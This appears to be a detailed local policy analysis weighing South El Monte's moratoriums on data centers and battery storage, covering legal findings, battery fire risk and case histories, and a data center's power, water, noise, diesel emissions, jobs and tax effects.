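Findings about data centers are harder to write, as Coachella's proposal shows. The city was dealing with a real developer, who planned a 240-acre campus, but staff had rejected the application as incomplete and nobody had resubmitted it. Bogard and Guiboa proposed four findings:

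- The city had no rules for data centers.
- Data centers "could impose substantial and potentially irreversible impacts" on water, power, air and the character of the community.
- Nobody had completed an environmental review.
- The city needed time to study the subject.

Only one of these describes a harm, and only as a possibility. The others are about the city's lack of preparation, an argument that failed for Huntington Park and Imperial County. The point about environmental review is nearly backwards, because a city normally starts that review by processing an application. Elsewhere in the document, Bogard and Guiboa are more specific, mentioning nitrogen oxides and fine particles from diesel generators, and noise that has disturbed the sleep of people living near data centers. A council that wanted its moratorium to survive a legal challenge would put those details in the findings and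 explain how a new permit would lead to those harms.

The remark about a hum, which Cabral appears to have read from South El Monte's findings, has the same weakness. It describes something that "could be audible," but the statute requires a harm that would result. If the rest of the data center findings are like this, the ordinance would probably fail even if an application were pending. The battery ordinance may well rest on a properly described danger. Its likely weakness is that no approval was near, but a judge who disliked the Huntington Park rule would have more grounds for upholding the battery ordinance than the data center one.

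### Why a permanent ban needs no emergency

A city must make an emergency finding only if it skips the usual procedure. Sills described the ordinary zoning power as allowing a city to "classify, exclude, restrict, and limit" what owners do with their land, within constitutional limits. That power doesn't depend on a current and immediate threat, or on whether anyone has applied.

The main drawback of adopting a permanent ban in the ordinary way is delay. Under Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9235*, a city ordinance normally takes effect 30 days after final passage. One exception is an ordinance that states the facts behind its urgency and is passed by four-fifths of the council. An ordinary ban doesn't need those facts or a four-fifths vote, so three of South El Monte's five council members could pass one. The permanent ban residents requested was therefore easier to defend against Cabral's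 objection than the 45-day moratorium the council granted.

Monterey Park's council extended its moratorium, ordered a ban and called a public vote at a single meeting. City Attorney Karl Berger called this a "belt, suspenders and girdle approach", LAist reported. Whether the earlier moratorium was lawful matters much less once a valid ban is in effect.

South El Monte could have skipped the moratorium and begun work on a ban in October. A developer might then have applied before the ban took effect, but filing an application doesn't usually give an owner the right to build under the old rules. A developer starting from nothing would also have had trouble getting a permit for a large data center within a few months, although a small project that the zoning code allowed by right might have been approved in time. The moratorium therefore protected the city from the fairly unlikely event that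 a developer would secure the right to build before the ban took effect.

An owner could also challenge a permanent ban as unreasonable or improperly adopted, and state law may limit what a city can do about batteries. But an opponent couldn't defeat the ban just by showing that there was no emergency.

### What a court could do about an expired moratorium

If the council did nothing after October 6, its moratoriums expired before a court was likely to rule on them. Jones issued his decision in Imperial County 66 days after the supervisors adopted the first moratorium, and that was a fast case. The original 45 days had run out by then, but the supervisors had voted for an extension, which the court could still set aside.

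Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a law that is no longer in force, because a ruling would change nothing. They can make an exception for the kind of dispute that always ends before an appeals court can hear it. Huntington Park's moratorium expired while the two sides were still filing their appeal briefs, and the city argued that the case was moot. The judges decided it anyway, declared the ordinance invalid and ordered the city to pay the association's costs. A court could do the same with South El Monte's moratorium. But the exception is optional, and judges might see little reason to use it now that the Huntington Park decision has settled the main question.

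Such a ruling would have little practical effect in South El Monte, which has no blocked application to revive. It would matter more if the council had extended the moratoriums, because a court could then order the city to stop enforcing them.

Large damages are also unlikely. Hill County, in rural Texas, repealed its data center moratorium within two weeks after a developer sued for $100 million (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes federal lawsuits in which developers elsewhere claim that moratoriums single them out and violate due process. Even a developer with a project can struggle to make that claim. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one such case partly because the company was inconsistent about what property interest it had, though it may be able to try again (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium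 Suit*). Magellan, which has no known plan for either use, would have trouble showing that the moratoriums cost it anything.

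## How much danger battery storage poses to neighbors

A battery fire is far more likely to force South El Monte residents out of their homes for a few days than to injure them. At recent failure rates, a large storage facility would have a substantial chance of at least one fire in twenty years, while a small one would probably never have any. Modern designs and fire codes help keep a fire from spreading, but they do little to reduce the number of people living within range of the smoke.

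### The La Verne fire

The fire that Amy Smith cited to the council began at about 11:40 a.m. on September 22, 2026, at the Metropolitan Water District's F.E. Weymouth Water Treatment Plant in La Verne. KIRO 7's *Homes evacuated after fire at lithium-ion battery storage area* (2026) reports that the batteries stood near a field of solar panels and helped power the plant. They had no connection to a data center.

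The battery that burned filled a container 8 feet wide, 8 feet high and 20 feet long, and an identical one stood beside it. A small explosion went off in the burning container as firefighters arrived, so they kept their distance and sprayed water to stop the flames from spreading. At about 12:50 p.m. the county fire department declared a hazardous materials incident. It posted "Gather family and LEAVE NOW" on social media, according to *MWD Facility Fire in La Verne Prompts Evacuation Orders, School Closure* (2026). An elementary school and a high school kept everyone indoors, and the University of La Verne closed for the day. One plant employee went to the hospital after tripping and falling but was not severely injured.

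The flames had mostly died down by 2:30 p.m., but heat remained a problem for the next two and a half days. That evening the second container began to smoke and make popping sounds because the first had heated it. The temperature inside was in the low 70s Fahrenheit at midnight, about 90 by Wednesday morning and 116 on Thursday morning, according to *La Verne Authorities Await Help Mitigating Lithium Battery Fire* (2026). Crews sprayed both containers, pausing at times to check whether they had cooled. On Wednesday afternoon temperatures in both jumped again. On Thursday afternoon crews shut the water off for about three hours, and this time the temperature rose and then leveled off. Specialists could then approach the batteries and start draining them, according to *Temperatures Stabilize in Fire-Damaged Battery Units at La Verne Facility* (2026).

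At that point, the evacuation order covered 186 units in a mobile home complex and more than 300 houses. Grace Elementary School stayed closed on Wednesday and Thursday. Officials lifted all the orders on Friday, September 25, after crews removed the damaged batteries overnight, according to FOX 11's *La Verne evacuations lifted after damaged battery modules removed* (2026). By then, the people closest to the plant had been away from home for nearly three days.

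Mark Savage, a battalion chief in the La Verne Fire Department, said air monitoring had found no health hazard by Thursday. The orders stayed in place because the batteries might still release toxic gases.

As of early December, nobody appears to have published the cause of the fire, the capacity of the system or the exact type of battery. Metropolitan planned four battery systems, including one in La Verne, and expected to complete them by mid-2022, according to California Water News Daily. If the agency kept to that schedule, the batteries were about four years old, which makes them older than anything a developer would install today but still fairly recent. Until investigators explain the cause, nobody can know whether current rules would have prevented the fire.

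### Thermal runaway

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes with a thin plastic film between them, all soaked in a flammable liquid. A grid battery contains many thousands of cells, which manufacturers pack into modules and stack in racks. Fires usually develop like this:

1. Something overheats a cell. Voice of San Diego (2024) lists overcharging, hot surroundings and physical damage as possible causes.
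2. The materials inside the cell start to break down, which gives off more heat. Once the cell produces heat faster than it can shed it, the temperature keeps climbing even if the original cause has gone away.
3. The plastic film melts and the electrodes touch. This short circuit turns much of the cell's remaining electrical energy into heat.
4. Pressure builds until the cell bursts or vents gas, which can catch fire.
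5. The heat sets off the next cell.

This chain reaction is called thermal runaway. Smothering it doesn't work well because some battery materials release oxygen as they break down. Water can cool a container from outside, but little of it reaches cells inside sealed modules. Fire crews therefore usually let the fire burn out while they spray the surrounding containers. They did this in Escondido in September 2024, where the fire stayed in one of 24 containers, according to BEST Magazine.

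Battery fires can also produce hydrogen fluoride and other toxic or flammable gases, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2026). Flammable gas that collects in a closed space can explode. In Arizona in April 2019, gas built up inside a battery container and ignited when firefighters opened the door to investigate reports of smoke. Two of them were seriously hurt, according to pv magazine's *US energy storage facility knocked offline after batteries overheat* (2021). Firefighters therefore have good reason to wait before opening doors, which makes evacuations longer.

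A fire also doesn't use up all the energy in a battery. Brandon Coatney, La Verne's fire chief, said the first container was reduced to little more than melted components but probably still held some energy. Nobody can switch off a charged, damaged cell, and it may go into thermal runaway days or weeks later. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that tracks battery failures, lists one US fire that officials declared out after a day. It reignited several times, and the fire department didn't leave until nearly 17 days after the fire began.

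### Moss Landing

California's best-known battery fire was much bigger. It began on January 16, 2025, at Vistra's storage facility in Moss Landing, on the coast south of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that officials told about 1,500 people to leave and closed part of Highway 1. The fire damaged about 55% of the roughly 100,000 battery modules in the 300 MW facility. It burned for two days and flared up again on February 18.

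The lot where South El Monte rejected a warehouse has room for a battery of about that power. But a new facility there would probably look quite different from the one that burned.

Vistra had put the Moss Landing batteries inside a single long building, a former turbine hall, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Fire at Moss Landing Energy Storage Facility*. In such a building, fire can spread from rack to rack, smoke and gas collect under the roof, and firefighters can't safely enter to protect the batteries that aren't yet burning. Separate outdoor containers have open air between them, and crews can cool nearby containers from outside. The other battery installations at Moss Landing, in separate parts of the site, did not burn.

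The hall's batteries also had a different chemistry, nickel manganese cobalt (NMC). Many manufacturers of grid batteries have since switched to lithium iron phosphate (LFP), partly because it is less prone to thermal runaway, according to Science Feedback's *Are grid battery storage systems fire-prone?*.

Although LFP batteries are less prone to fire, an LFP system of 4 MW and 17.9 MWh caught fire in Warwick, New York, in December 2025, according to EPRI's *Failure Event*. One container burned. The operator's statement, in Village of Warwick's *Convergent Energy* (2025), reports that the fire was out within 24 hours, that nobody was hurt and that hazardous materials crews measured safe air all weekend. If South El Monte had a battery fire, it would probably be more like Warwick's than Moss Landing's. The La Verne fire was between those two in severity. It did not consume the second container,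 but the two stood close enough for the heat to damage it, which probably prolonged the evacuation.

Moss Landing was in the news in September 2026, apparently because of the cleanup rather than a new fire. On September 8, EPA announced the final phase, in which Vistra is demolishing the burned building to reach the batteries still inside. Crews had already removed nearly 40,000 intact batteries. EPA expects the work to finish in mid-2027, almost two and a half years after the two-day fire. Vistra is paying for the cleanup, but neighbors have had to live near damaged batteries since the fire.

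The cause was still unknown nearly five months later, when Pacific Gas & Electric tried to restart its own batteries next door. The utility called off the restart almost immediately after workers found a failed clamp and a coolant leak, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### How often batteries catch fire

The most widely used figures come from EPRI's *BESS Failure Incident Database*. EPRI collects reports of fires, explosions and similar failures worldwide from news media and public documents, leaving out home batteries, and compares the number of incidents with the total battery capacity installed so far. Its calculation includes 33 nonpublic incidents, but EPRI acknowledges that it may miss others, especially those that only local media covered.

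By this measure the failure rate fell 99% between 2018 and 2025. Each battery became much less likely to fail, but the number of incidents stayed at around ten a year through 2023, according to EPRI Journal (2026), while the number of batteries grew enormously.

SEIA's *Battery Energy Storage System Safety* (2026) gives a 2025 rate of 0.03 fires per gigawatt-hour (GWh, or 1,000 MWh) of installed storage. SEIA, the solar industry's trade association, supports battery storage and so has an interest in a low number. But the number seems about right, since ten incidents a year across the roughly 300 GWh installed worldwide in 2024 also works out to 0.03 per GWh.

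The expected number of fires at one site over 20 years, *n*, is the rate multiplied by the facility's size in GWh and by 20. If fires occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). The table assumes each facility can run at full power for four hours.

| Facility | Energy | Expected fires in 20 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small facility, 10 MW | 40 MWh | 0.02 | 2% |
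| Size of the Covina proposal, 110 MW | 440 MWh | 0.26 | 23% |
| Warehouse lot in South El Monte, 300 MW | 1,200 MWh | 0.72 | 51% |

These rough estimates are higher than the number the industry usually quotes. Stephanie Shaw of EPRI told Science Feedback that only 0.3% of projects had a failure in 2024 that led to a fire with potential safety concerns. At that rate, about 6% would have such a fire over twenty years. The estimates are consistent with Shaw's figure, because the rate in the table implies a 0.3% chance per year for a 100 MWh facility. A facility with twelve times as many batteries has a higher risk because more of them could fail.

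The table could be too pessimistic about later years. EPRI found that 72% of incidents happened during construction, commissioning or the first two years of operation, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage failure incident rate dropped 97% between 2018 and 2023*. But installed capacity grew from 11 GWh in 2018 to over 300 GWh in 2024. At that pace, about two-thirds of the world's grid batteries were less than two years old at any given time, so most incidents would involve new batteries even if the risk didn't fall with age. There is very little evidence about how batteries behave at fifteen or twenty years, and the risk could rise or fall.

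Incident rates also differ between sites. A 560 MWh facility in Valley Center, in San Diego County, had two incidents within 18 months, far more than average. They occurred in April 2022 and September 2023, and the second damaged a single container. Who builds and runs a facility may therefore matter as much as its size.

In a facility with hundreds of containers, a fire will most likely burn only one of them, so a fire listed in the table isn't necessarily a disaster. Neighbors would still have to leave or stay indoors until firefighters were sure that the other containers were safe.

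### The case for relying on standards

The storage industry argues for standards instead of bans, much as Frankie Jimenez did for data centers. SEIA calls restrictions on storage counterproductive because most past incidents involved systems that predate modern standards. It emphasizes three of these:

- UL 9540 is a safety certification for the whole system, covering electrical, mechanical, thermal and fire hazards.
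- UL 9540A is a fire test. Laboratories force a cell into thermal runaway, then see how far the fire spreads through a module, a unit and a full installation. The results help determine what fire protection a site needs.
- NFPA 855 is the installation standard. It covers gas detection, ventilation, explosion control and fire suppression, and it requires the owner to keep an emergency plan on site for firefighters. The latest edition is from 2026.

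California's State Fire Marshal adopted NFPA 855 in March 2025, according to SEIA. SB 38, a 2023 state law, requires storage facilities to prepare an emergency plan with local agencies, including steps to protect surrounding residents. SB 283, a 2025 state law, requires developers to consult the local fire authority before applying for a permit and to pay for an inspection before the facility starts operating.

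There is good evidence that this kind of oversight can work. Utility Dive reported that EPRI, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the software company TWAICE studied 81 incidents and found that the problem usually started outside the battery cells and modules, in components such as controls. The most common root cause was poor integration, assembly or construction. An inspector is much more likely to catch a badly installed cooling line than a hidden defect in one cell among thousands.

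But standards protect people only when owners follow them. Judy Jeevarajan, who directs battery safety research at UL Research Institutes, told Science Feedback that tests of worst-case events may not be common for every installation design because they take time and money. After the Warwick fire, the village's mayor said the system was unauthorized and the manufacturer and operator had dismissed a request for additional safety monitoring, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage fire in Upstate New York involved unauthorised system, mayor says*. The operator had not responded to the outlet's questions before publication. If the mayor is right, the rules failed in Warwick because nobody enforced them. South El Monte would need city or county staff who know enough about batteries to enforce its rules.

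### Why density matters

Residents can accept all of this and still object to the location, because their homes would be just as close to the batteries even if a standard made a fire less likely and kept it in one container.

The 2024 evacuation in Escondido covered about a square mile. South El Monte averages about 6,900 residents per square mile, more than a third of its population. Officials sometimes clear a much larger area as a precaution. When a battery caught fire at a solar plant in rural Monterey County in August 2025, the sheriff ordered everyone within two miles to leave, then lifted the order about three hours later, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Fire at Arevon Energy’s California solar-plus-storage facility*. That radius covers 12.6 square miles, over four times the area of South El Monte, so a similar order there would empty the whole city and parts of its neighbors.

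Fire codes do not deal with this problem. California's code generally requires only about 10 feet between outdoor batteries and the nearest lot line or building, a distance meant to stop flames from spreading. AB 303, a state bill introduced shortly after the Moss Landing fire, would have kept large storage facilities at least 3,200 feet from homes and schools, but it didn't become law. Probably no lot in South El Monte is that far from a home, so the bill would have effectively banned large facilities there.

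Jeevarajan also urged caution about large batteries "near or in habitable areas" because of toxic smoke and the risk of explosions. Her advice is more credible because her institute tests batteries and doesn't oppose them.

The record on lasting harm is more reassuring. SEIA cites a study of 35 major US battery fires between 2012 and 2024, which found no documented case of air, soil or water contamination that required remediation. The study was done for American Clean Power, another trade group that supports storage, and it stops just before the Moss Landing fire, the one most likely to have changed the result. Even so, none of the reports on La Verne, Escondido or Warwick describes a neighbor seriously injured by smoke or flames.

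The residents therefore have a stronger case against a large facility than against battery storage in general. A 300 MW installation on the warehouse lot would have a real chance of forcing thousands of people to evacuate at some point. A single container of batteries, installed to lower a factory's electricity bill, would pose a much smaller risk, which the city could manage by requiring generous spacing, a safer chemistry and a plan approved by firefighters.

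### What the grid gains

Batteries also reduce some dangers. The power they supply in the evening can help prevent blackouts, which can kill people by cutting off air conditioning during heat waves. In *Building Community Support for Energy Storage*, Gardow (2026) credits storage with ending California's calls for people to cut their power use, and reports that the risk of outages during heat waves in Texas fell from 16% to 1%. Gardow works for EPRI, and her presentation gives few details of how these benefits were calculated, but the general claim that storage helps prevent blackouts is plausible.

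Metropolitan designed its battery systems, including those at La Verne, to store surplus power and to run without the grid during an outage, which could help a plant keep treating water.

Storage can also replace power from gas plants, whose pollution harms people every day but gets little attention. Science Feedback cites a 2007 study that attributed 2.8 air pollution deaths to each terawatt-hour of gas power. A 300 MW battery that delivered its full 1,200 MWh every day would supply about 0.44 terawatt-hours a year. If all of that replaced gas power, it would prevent roughly one death a year. This estimate is probably too high for California today, because the study is old and a battery doesn't always replace gas. But even a tenth of that benefit would prevent two or three deaths over twenty years, which is large compared with the harm from battery fires, most of which have only caused evacuations.

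South El Monte would get only a small part of these benefits. The United States has installed more than 50,000 MW of storage since 2019, according to American Clean Power's *2025 U.S. Energy Storage Installations Set New Record, Surpass 2024 by 52%*, so even a 300 MW facility would add less than 1% to the total. The grid could easily do without one in South El Monte if developers could build elsewhere. If every city in the region refused storage for the same reason, developers would have to build the batteries farther from the people who use the power, or not build them.

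People who already live near batteries may be less worried than those who spoke in South El Monte. In preliminary survey results that Gardow presented, 86% of respondents who had lived near battery storage for two years either supported more batteries or were neutral. The survey sampled 1,000 people nationally, probably few of whom lived near a battery facility, and it came out three months before the La Verne fire.

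## What a data center would cost and bring a small city

A data center like the one proposed in Monterey Park would probably bother its neighbors less than most South El Monte residents fear, except when the power goes out and its diesel generators start. It would employ very few people. The best argument for one is tax revenue, much of which depends on whether the city taxes electricity.

### The Monterey Park project

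No data center has been proposed in South El Monte, so the best available example is the Saturn Street project in Monterey Park. Most of the project's technical figures come from the City of Monterey Park's *1977 Saturn Data Center Project Public Review Draft Initial Study/Mitigated Negative Declaration* (2024), which the consulting firm Kimley-Horn worked on for the city. The study concluded that the project would not significantly harm the environment if the developer took certain precautions.

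The study describes an early version of the project, a one-story building of 218,400 square feet. A year later, the planned building had grown to 247,480 square feet, but the City of Monterey Park's *1977 Saturn Data Center City Council Public Hearing Notice* (2025) still used the 2024 study. The study counted 14 diesel generators of 4 MW each, including two spares, while later descriptions list 24. Global Energy Monitor's *1977 Saturn Data Center Project power station* lists 96 MW of diesel capacity, which matches 24 generators of that size. Peak demand stayed just under 50 MW, so the larger version would have had nearly twice the backup power it needed.

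The site covers 15.8 acres of an office park. A bank used the existing building as offices and a data center until 2016. The nearest homes are 65 feet west of the site's edge, and others are about 165 feet to the northeast.

A data center of this size can fit on much less land. In Silicon Valley, a developer proposed a four-story, 244,068-square-foot building on 5.12 acres, according to CEQAnet's *Bowers Backup Generating Facility Draft Environmental Impact Report*. The 10.5-acre warehouse lot in South El Monte could hold two such buildings, unless the city limited their height.

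### How much electricity it would use

The study assumed that the building would draw its maximum power every hour of the year:

49.999 MW × 8,760 hours = 437,991 MWh

Parking lot lights bring the total to 438,015 MWh. Southern California Edison's bill examples usually assume that a household uses 500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, or 6 MWh a year. At that rate, the total equals the annual use of about 73,000 households.

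That is far more than the 40,000 homes in Shaolei Ren's estimate, which works out to about 11 MWh per home, close to the national average. Edison's customers typically use less.

But no data center runs at its maximum all year. This one would have had 36 MW for its servers, and the study put the whole building's electricity use at 1.2 times that of the servers alone. The last row of the table is based on the servers averaging 70% of full power, which is a guess.

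| Assumption | Average draw | Electricity per year | Edison households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum demand all year | 50 MW | 438,000 MWh | 73,000 |
| All servers at full power | 43 MW | 378,000 MWh | 63,000 |
| Servers at 70% of full power | 30 MW | 265,000 MWh | 44,000 |

So 40,000 homes may be about right after all, though for the wrong reason.

Any of these amounts would be enormous for a small city. Je-Show Yang, who opposed the project in a guest opinion for the news site Colorado Boulevard, wrote that it would use 1.7 times as much electricity as all of Monterey Park's homes. With about 20,000 households using 6 MWh a year each, the true ratio would be between 2 and 4. The project would add little to the region's demand. The study put the increase at 0.64% of Los Angeles County's electricity use and gave the same percentage for Edison's total demand, although its own numbers for Edison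 work out to 0.4%.

The data center would probably have rented space to ordinary business customers, at least at first, rather than trained large AI models. The plans allowed 10 kilowatts for each cabinet of servers, while a cabinet of the latest AI chips can draw more than 100.

### Electricity bills

Whether a data center raises other people's bills depends on who pays for the equipment and power it needs. The California Public Utilities Commission decides how much Edison may collect from its customers, and Edison spreads most of its costs across its whole territory.

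Equipment that serves only the data center is the simplest cost, because the developer can pay for it. In Monterey Park, this would have included an on-site substation. The connection would also have needed seven or eight steel poles for a new 66-kilovolt line and minor equipment at two existing substations. ABC7's *Monterey Park neighbors push back on proposed data center* reported that the developer promised "no pass-through costs" for residents and a power distribution system "entirely funded by the applicant."

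The developer could not fully guarantee that promise because it doesn't set electricity rates. If Edison has to enlarge a substation or transmission line that many customers share, it can recover the cost through everyone's rates for decades. Higher demand at peak hours can also force Edison to buy more expensive power.

But a data center pays rates too, and those rates cover part of the cost of the existing grid. The effect on everyone else comes down to a subtraction:

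cost to other customers = new shared costs − the data center's contribution to shared costs

If the result is negative, other customers save money. That could well have happened in Monterey Park. Edison had already enlarged the Mesa substation across the street, and its customers have to pay for that upgrade whether or not a data center uses it. Edison also told the city it had enough power for the project.

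Even if the data center cost Edison more than it paid, household bills would barely rise. Edison has about 5 million customer accounts, so a shortfall of $10 million a year would come to $2 per account. South El Monte residents would pay about the same if the data center were built in any other city Edison serves. Higher bills are therefore a weak reason for a city ban, though they are a good reason for state regulation. A city also can't fix the problem with permit conditions, because it has no authority over Edison's rates.

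The state rules in force at the start of 2026 gave customers little protection. SB 57, a 2025 law, provides for a study of whether data centers shift costs onto other customers but doesn't forbid them to do so. In July 2025 the commission let Pacific Gas & Electric, the main utility in northern California, make very large customers pay up front for their transmission connections, but that rule doesn't apply to Edison.

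### Water

The project would have used very little water for cooling. Its 23 rooftop chillers would have circulated the same liquid through a closed loop and released the heat into the air, much as a home air conditioner does. Many data centers instead cool by evaporation, which saves electricity but consumes water all day.

The study estimated water use at 33,031 gallons a day, or about 12 million gallons a year. Madeline Ocampo's claim of "millions of gallons" was correct, but landscaping accounted for 43% of the total. The study calculated most of the rest using standard rates for offices and warehouses, which probably overstate what a nearly empty building would use. The developer's engineer expected the server halls to need about 200 gallons a day, compared with 3,299 in the study.

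The study calculated an increase of 3,962 gallons a day over existing use. This is misleading because it assumed normal water use at the old office building, which had been empty for years. If only the landscaping was still using water, the real increase would have been nearly 19,000 gallons a day. But even the full 33,031 gallons equals 0.4% of the city's expected demand in 2025.

With evaporative cooling, 36 MW of servers at full power would have used about 150 million gallons of water a year, or more than 5% of Monterey Park's water, based on a common industry average of 1.8 liters per kWh of server electricity. A city that allows data centers should require closed-loop cooling in the permit and limit annual water use, so a later owner can't switch systems. The chillers would use somewhat more electricity, but saving the water is probably worth it in a dry region.

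### Noise

*Noise and Vibration Analysis Memorandum* (Wyss and Pradhan, 2024) compares the predicted noise at the nearest homes with measurements taken there on one day in January 2024. Wyss and Pradhan, consultants at Kimley-Horn, addressed the memo to the developer's chief executive. The acoustics firm Veneklasen Associates did the measurements and modeling.

Noise levels are in A-weighted decibels (dBA), which give less weight to pitches that people hear poorly. The last column combines the existing noise with the data center's. It isn't the sum of the two levels, because the decibel scale is logarithmic. Two equal sounds together are 3 dBA louder than one.

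| Homes | Time | Existing noise | Data center alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | Day | 56 | 50 | 57 |
| West | Night | 54 | 50 | 55.5 |
| Northeast | Day | 61 | 56 | 62 |
| Northeast | Night | 56 | 56 | 59 |

Wyss and Pradhan describe a 3 dBA increase in traffic noise as barely perceptible, so the homes to the northeast would have had a slight increase at night, and the others a smaller one. In the model, every chiller runs at full capacity around the clock, which probably overstates the noise on a cool night. But the results also depend on a 16-foot rooftop sound barrier working as designed.

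The project only just met Monterey Park's noise limit at the northeastern homes. The city's usual nighttime limit for homes is 50 dBA, and the data center would have reached 56 dBA. The code allows more noise where the area is already louder, and the existing level there was also 56 dBA. However, the code refers to the *median* existing noise, while the memo's figures are labeled as averages. Near a road, a few loud vehicles can pull the average above the median, so the project might have failed a stricter reading of the rule.

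A steady hum can also bother people more than its decibel level suggests, because chillers can run all night and the A-weighted decibel scale gives less weight to low-pitched sounds. A city can reasonably regulate that hum, though it may not be an emergency.

Noise is also one of the easiest harms for a city to control. The city could set a fixed nighttime limit at the property line, with no exception for areas that are already loud, and a separate limit for low frequencies. It could also require measurements after the building opens. If the building is too loud, the owner can add barriers or quieter fans. The predictions suggest that good equipment and enough distance can keep data centers of this size fairly quiet, although Hirag Balian told Monterey Park's council that large data centers have "no slow mode."

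Monterey Park's code exempts the generators from noise limits during an emergency, so nobody modeled the sound of 12 running at once.

### Diesel exhaust and health

Diesel exhaust is the most serious local concern, and the city's study dealt with it poorly by leaving the generators out of its emissions estimate. The estimate covered only sources such as employees' cars and landscaping equipment. It put daily emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, at 0.25 pounds, compared with a threshold of 55 pounds set by the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the regional air regulator.

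The study's reasons for this were that a power failure was "hypothetical" and that the air district would limit emissions from testing through its own permits. The second reason is fair, but the first is weak, since developers install generators because they expect the power to fail sometimes.

Federal rules limit large diesel generators built to an older standard, Tier 2, to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons combined per kWh. The newer standard for the largest generators, Tier 4, allows 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh. The table uses these limits to give a rough estimate of emissions from the study's 4 MW generators at full power.

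| Event | Tier 2 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one generator for 30 minutes | 28 lb | 3 lb |
| Running 12 generators for one hour | 680 lb | 71 lb |
| Running 12 generators for 24 hours | 16,000 lb | 1,700 lb |

Routine testing could therefore stay below the threshold, especially with cleaner engines. Emissions from a one-hour outage would exceed it even with Tier 4 engines, and those from a day-long outage would be about 30 times the threshold. The threshold is a guide for environmental studies, not a level at which people fall ill, but the homes would be very close to the exhaust.

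Wyss and Pradhan expected the operator to test each generator for 15 to 30 minutes a month, or 3 to 6 hours a year. The energy estimate in the city's study allowed for up to 50 hours of testing per generator each year, which would burn about 199,000 gallons of diesel across all the generators.

The Center for Biological Diversity (2026), an advocacy group that has criticized several data center projects, wrote about one in Placer County. It said diesel generators emit 200 to 600 times more nitrogen oxides per unit of electricity than well-controlled gas plants, and credited the comparison to the South Coast air district. This difference is a good reason not to run a data center on diesel, but with 6 hours of testing a year, the generators would produce less than 0.1% of the electricity the building uses.

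Diesel engines also emit fine particles, and Meredith Stevenson of the same group told ABC7 that generator pollution causes asthma, lung cancer and heart problems. Long-term exposure does have these effects, but the risk from a few hours of testing a year is probably small, though there seem to be no measurements from comparable sites in the valley to confirm this. The study estimated that the two years of construction, with diesel machines running nearly every day, would add a cancer risk of 2.5 in a million for the nearest residents, below the district's threshold of 10 in a million.

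A city and the air district can reduce these risks a good deal. The Silicon Valley project planned to use 32 Tier 4 generators of 3 MW each, so clean engines are available at roughly this size. The City of San José limited testing at a data center there to 24 hours per generator a year and required the operator to keep records. It also required a letter about air quality compliance before anyone could occupy the building. South El Monte could also ban testing during school hours or on smoggy days. None of these measures would help much in a long blackout. To reduce the risks then, the city would have to require cleaner backup power or keep the generators farther from homes.

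Fuel storage is a smaller risk. Each of the 14 generators would have sat on a 7,000-gallon diesel tank, enough to run it for 24 hours, and together the tanks would have held 98,000 gallons.

The Los Angeles area already has data centers with many generators. In 2012 El Segundo approved up to 14 generators for an existing data center, and the owner later applied for a fifteenth, according to CEQAnet's *444 North Nash Street Data Center Project*. LAist's *How Monterey Park residents pushed back on a data center* reported that dozens of data centers operate in the region. South El Monte's staff could measure noise and air quality near a few of them, and the council would learn more from those measurements than from another developer's forecast.

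### Why large rural campuses are a poor comparison

Much of the alarming news about data centers concerns campuses that use hundreds of megawatts or more. A 50 MW building in South El Monte would not have several of their problems.

Some of those campuses burn gas on site for months because the grid can't supply them yet. Plans for the Monterey Park project called for using no natural gas and running generators only for testing and emergencies. Very large campuses may also need new power plants and long transmission lines, while this project needed a short connection to nearby substations. In the mid-Atlantic states, demand from data centers has pushed up prices in a regional auction for power plant capacity, which raises everyone's bills. California buys capacity differently, so those increases don't directly apply there.

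The claim that a data center warms the ground up to 6.2 miles away also makes little sense for one this size. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. If 50 MW of heat spread evenly over a circle with that radius, it would add about 0.16 watts per square meter, while sunlight in Los Angeles averages more than 200. The air right next to the chillers could be noticeably warmer, but the air around homes miles away would not be.

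In a small city, more people live close to a data center's noise and exhaust than in a rural county, and less land is left for other uses.

### Jobs

LAist reported that the developer, HMC StratCap, told Monterey Park the project would create more than 200 jobs during construction. Construction would take about 24 months, according to the city's study. If 200 people worked the whole time, they would do 400 person-years of work. The actual total is probably lower, because demolition crews, ironworkers and electricians are needed at different stages.

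The finished building would have employed up to 26 people, 18 during the day and 8 at night. Over 20 years, those jobs would have provided up to 520 years of work, more than the construction. Most would have gone to people other than the construction workers, since an ironworker is unlikely to get a job monitoring servers, although tenants do need electricians when they replace equipment.

In California, a private developer generally doesn't have to pay union-level wages unless public money is involved, so the preference for union labor that Jason Baez mentioned is worth much less than a signed agreement. A council could include union wages and local hiring in its agreement with the developer.

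A warehouse would provide many more permanent jobs per acre than the data center. The data center's 26 employees amount to 1.6 jobs per acre, and even on a compact 5-acre site there would be only about 5 per acre. Planners often assume one warehouse worker for every 1,000 to 2,500 square feet, although automation can reduce the number of workers. At those rates, the 221,815-square-foot warehouse that South El Monte rejected would have employed about 90 to 220 people on 10.5 acres, or 8 to 21 per acre.

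Having few workers would keep traffic low, though. The study expected only 52 vehicle trips a day, on a street that already carried 889 vehicles. Of the two, the data center would bring far less traffic to Lexington-Gallatin Road but also far fewer jobs.

### Taxes

HMC StratCap said the data center would bring Monterey Park more than $5 million a year in taxes. Its lawyer, James Pugh, called the project "an economic engine for the City" in a letter attached to the City of Monterey Park's *Response to Your February 4, 2026 Letter Regarding Agenda Item 9.A* (2026). He said it would bring recurring revenue without straining fire and emergency services. Both had an obvious interest in a high estimate, and neither statement breaks the revenue down by tax.

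**Utility tax.** Many California cities charge a percentage of each electricity bill. If the data center paid 15 cents per kWh, a rough guess for a customer this large, it would spend $40 million to $66 million a year on electricity. Each percentage point of tax would raise $400,000 to $660,000 a year, so a 5% tax would raise $2 million to $3.3 million.

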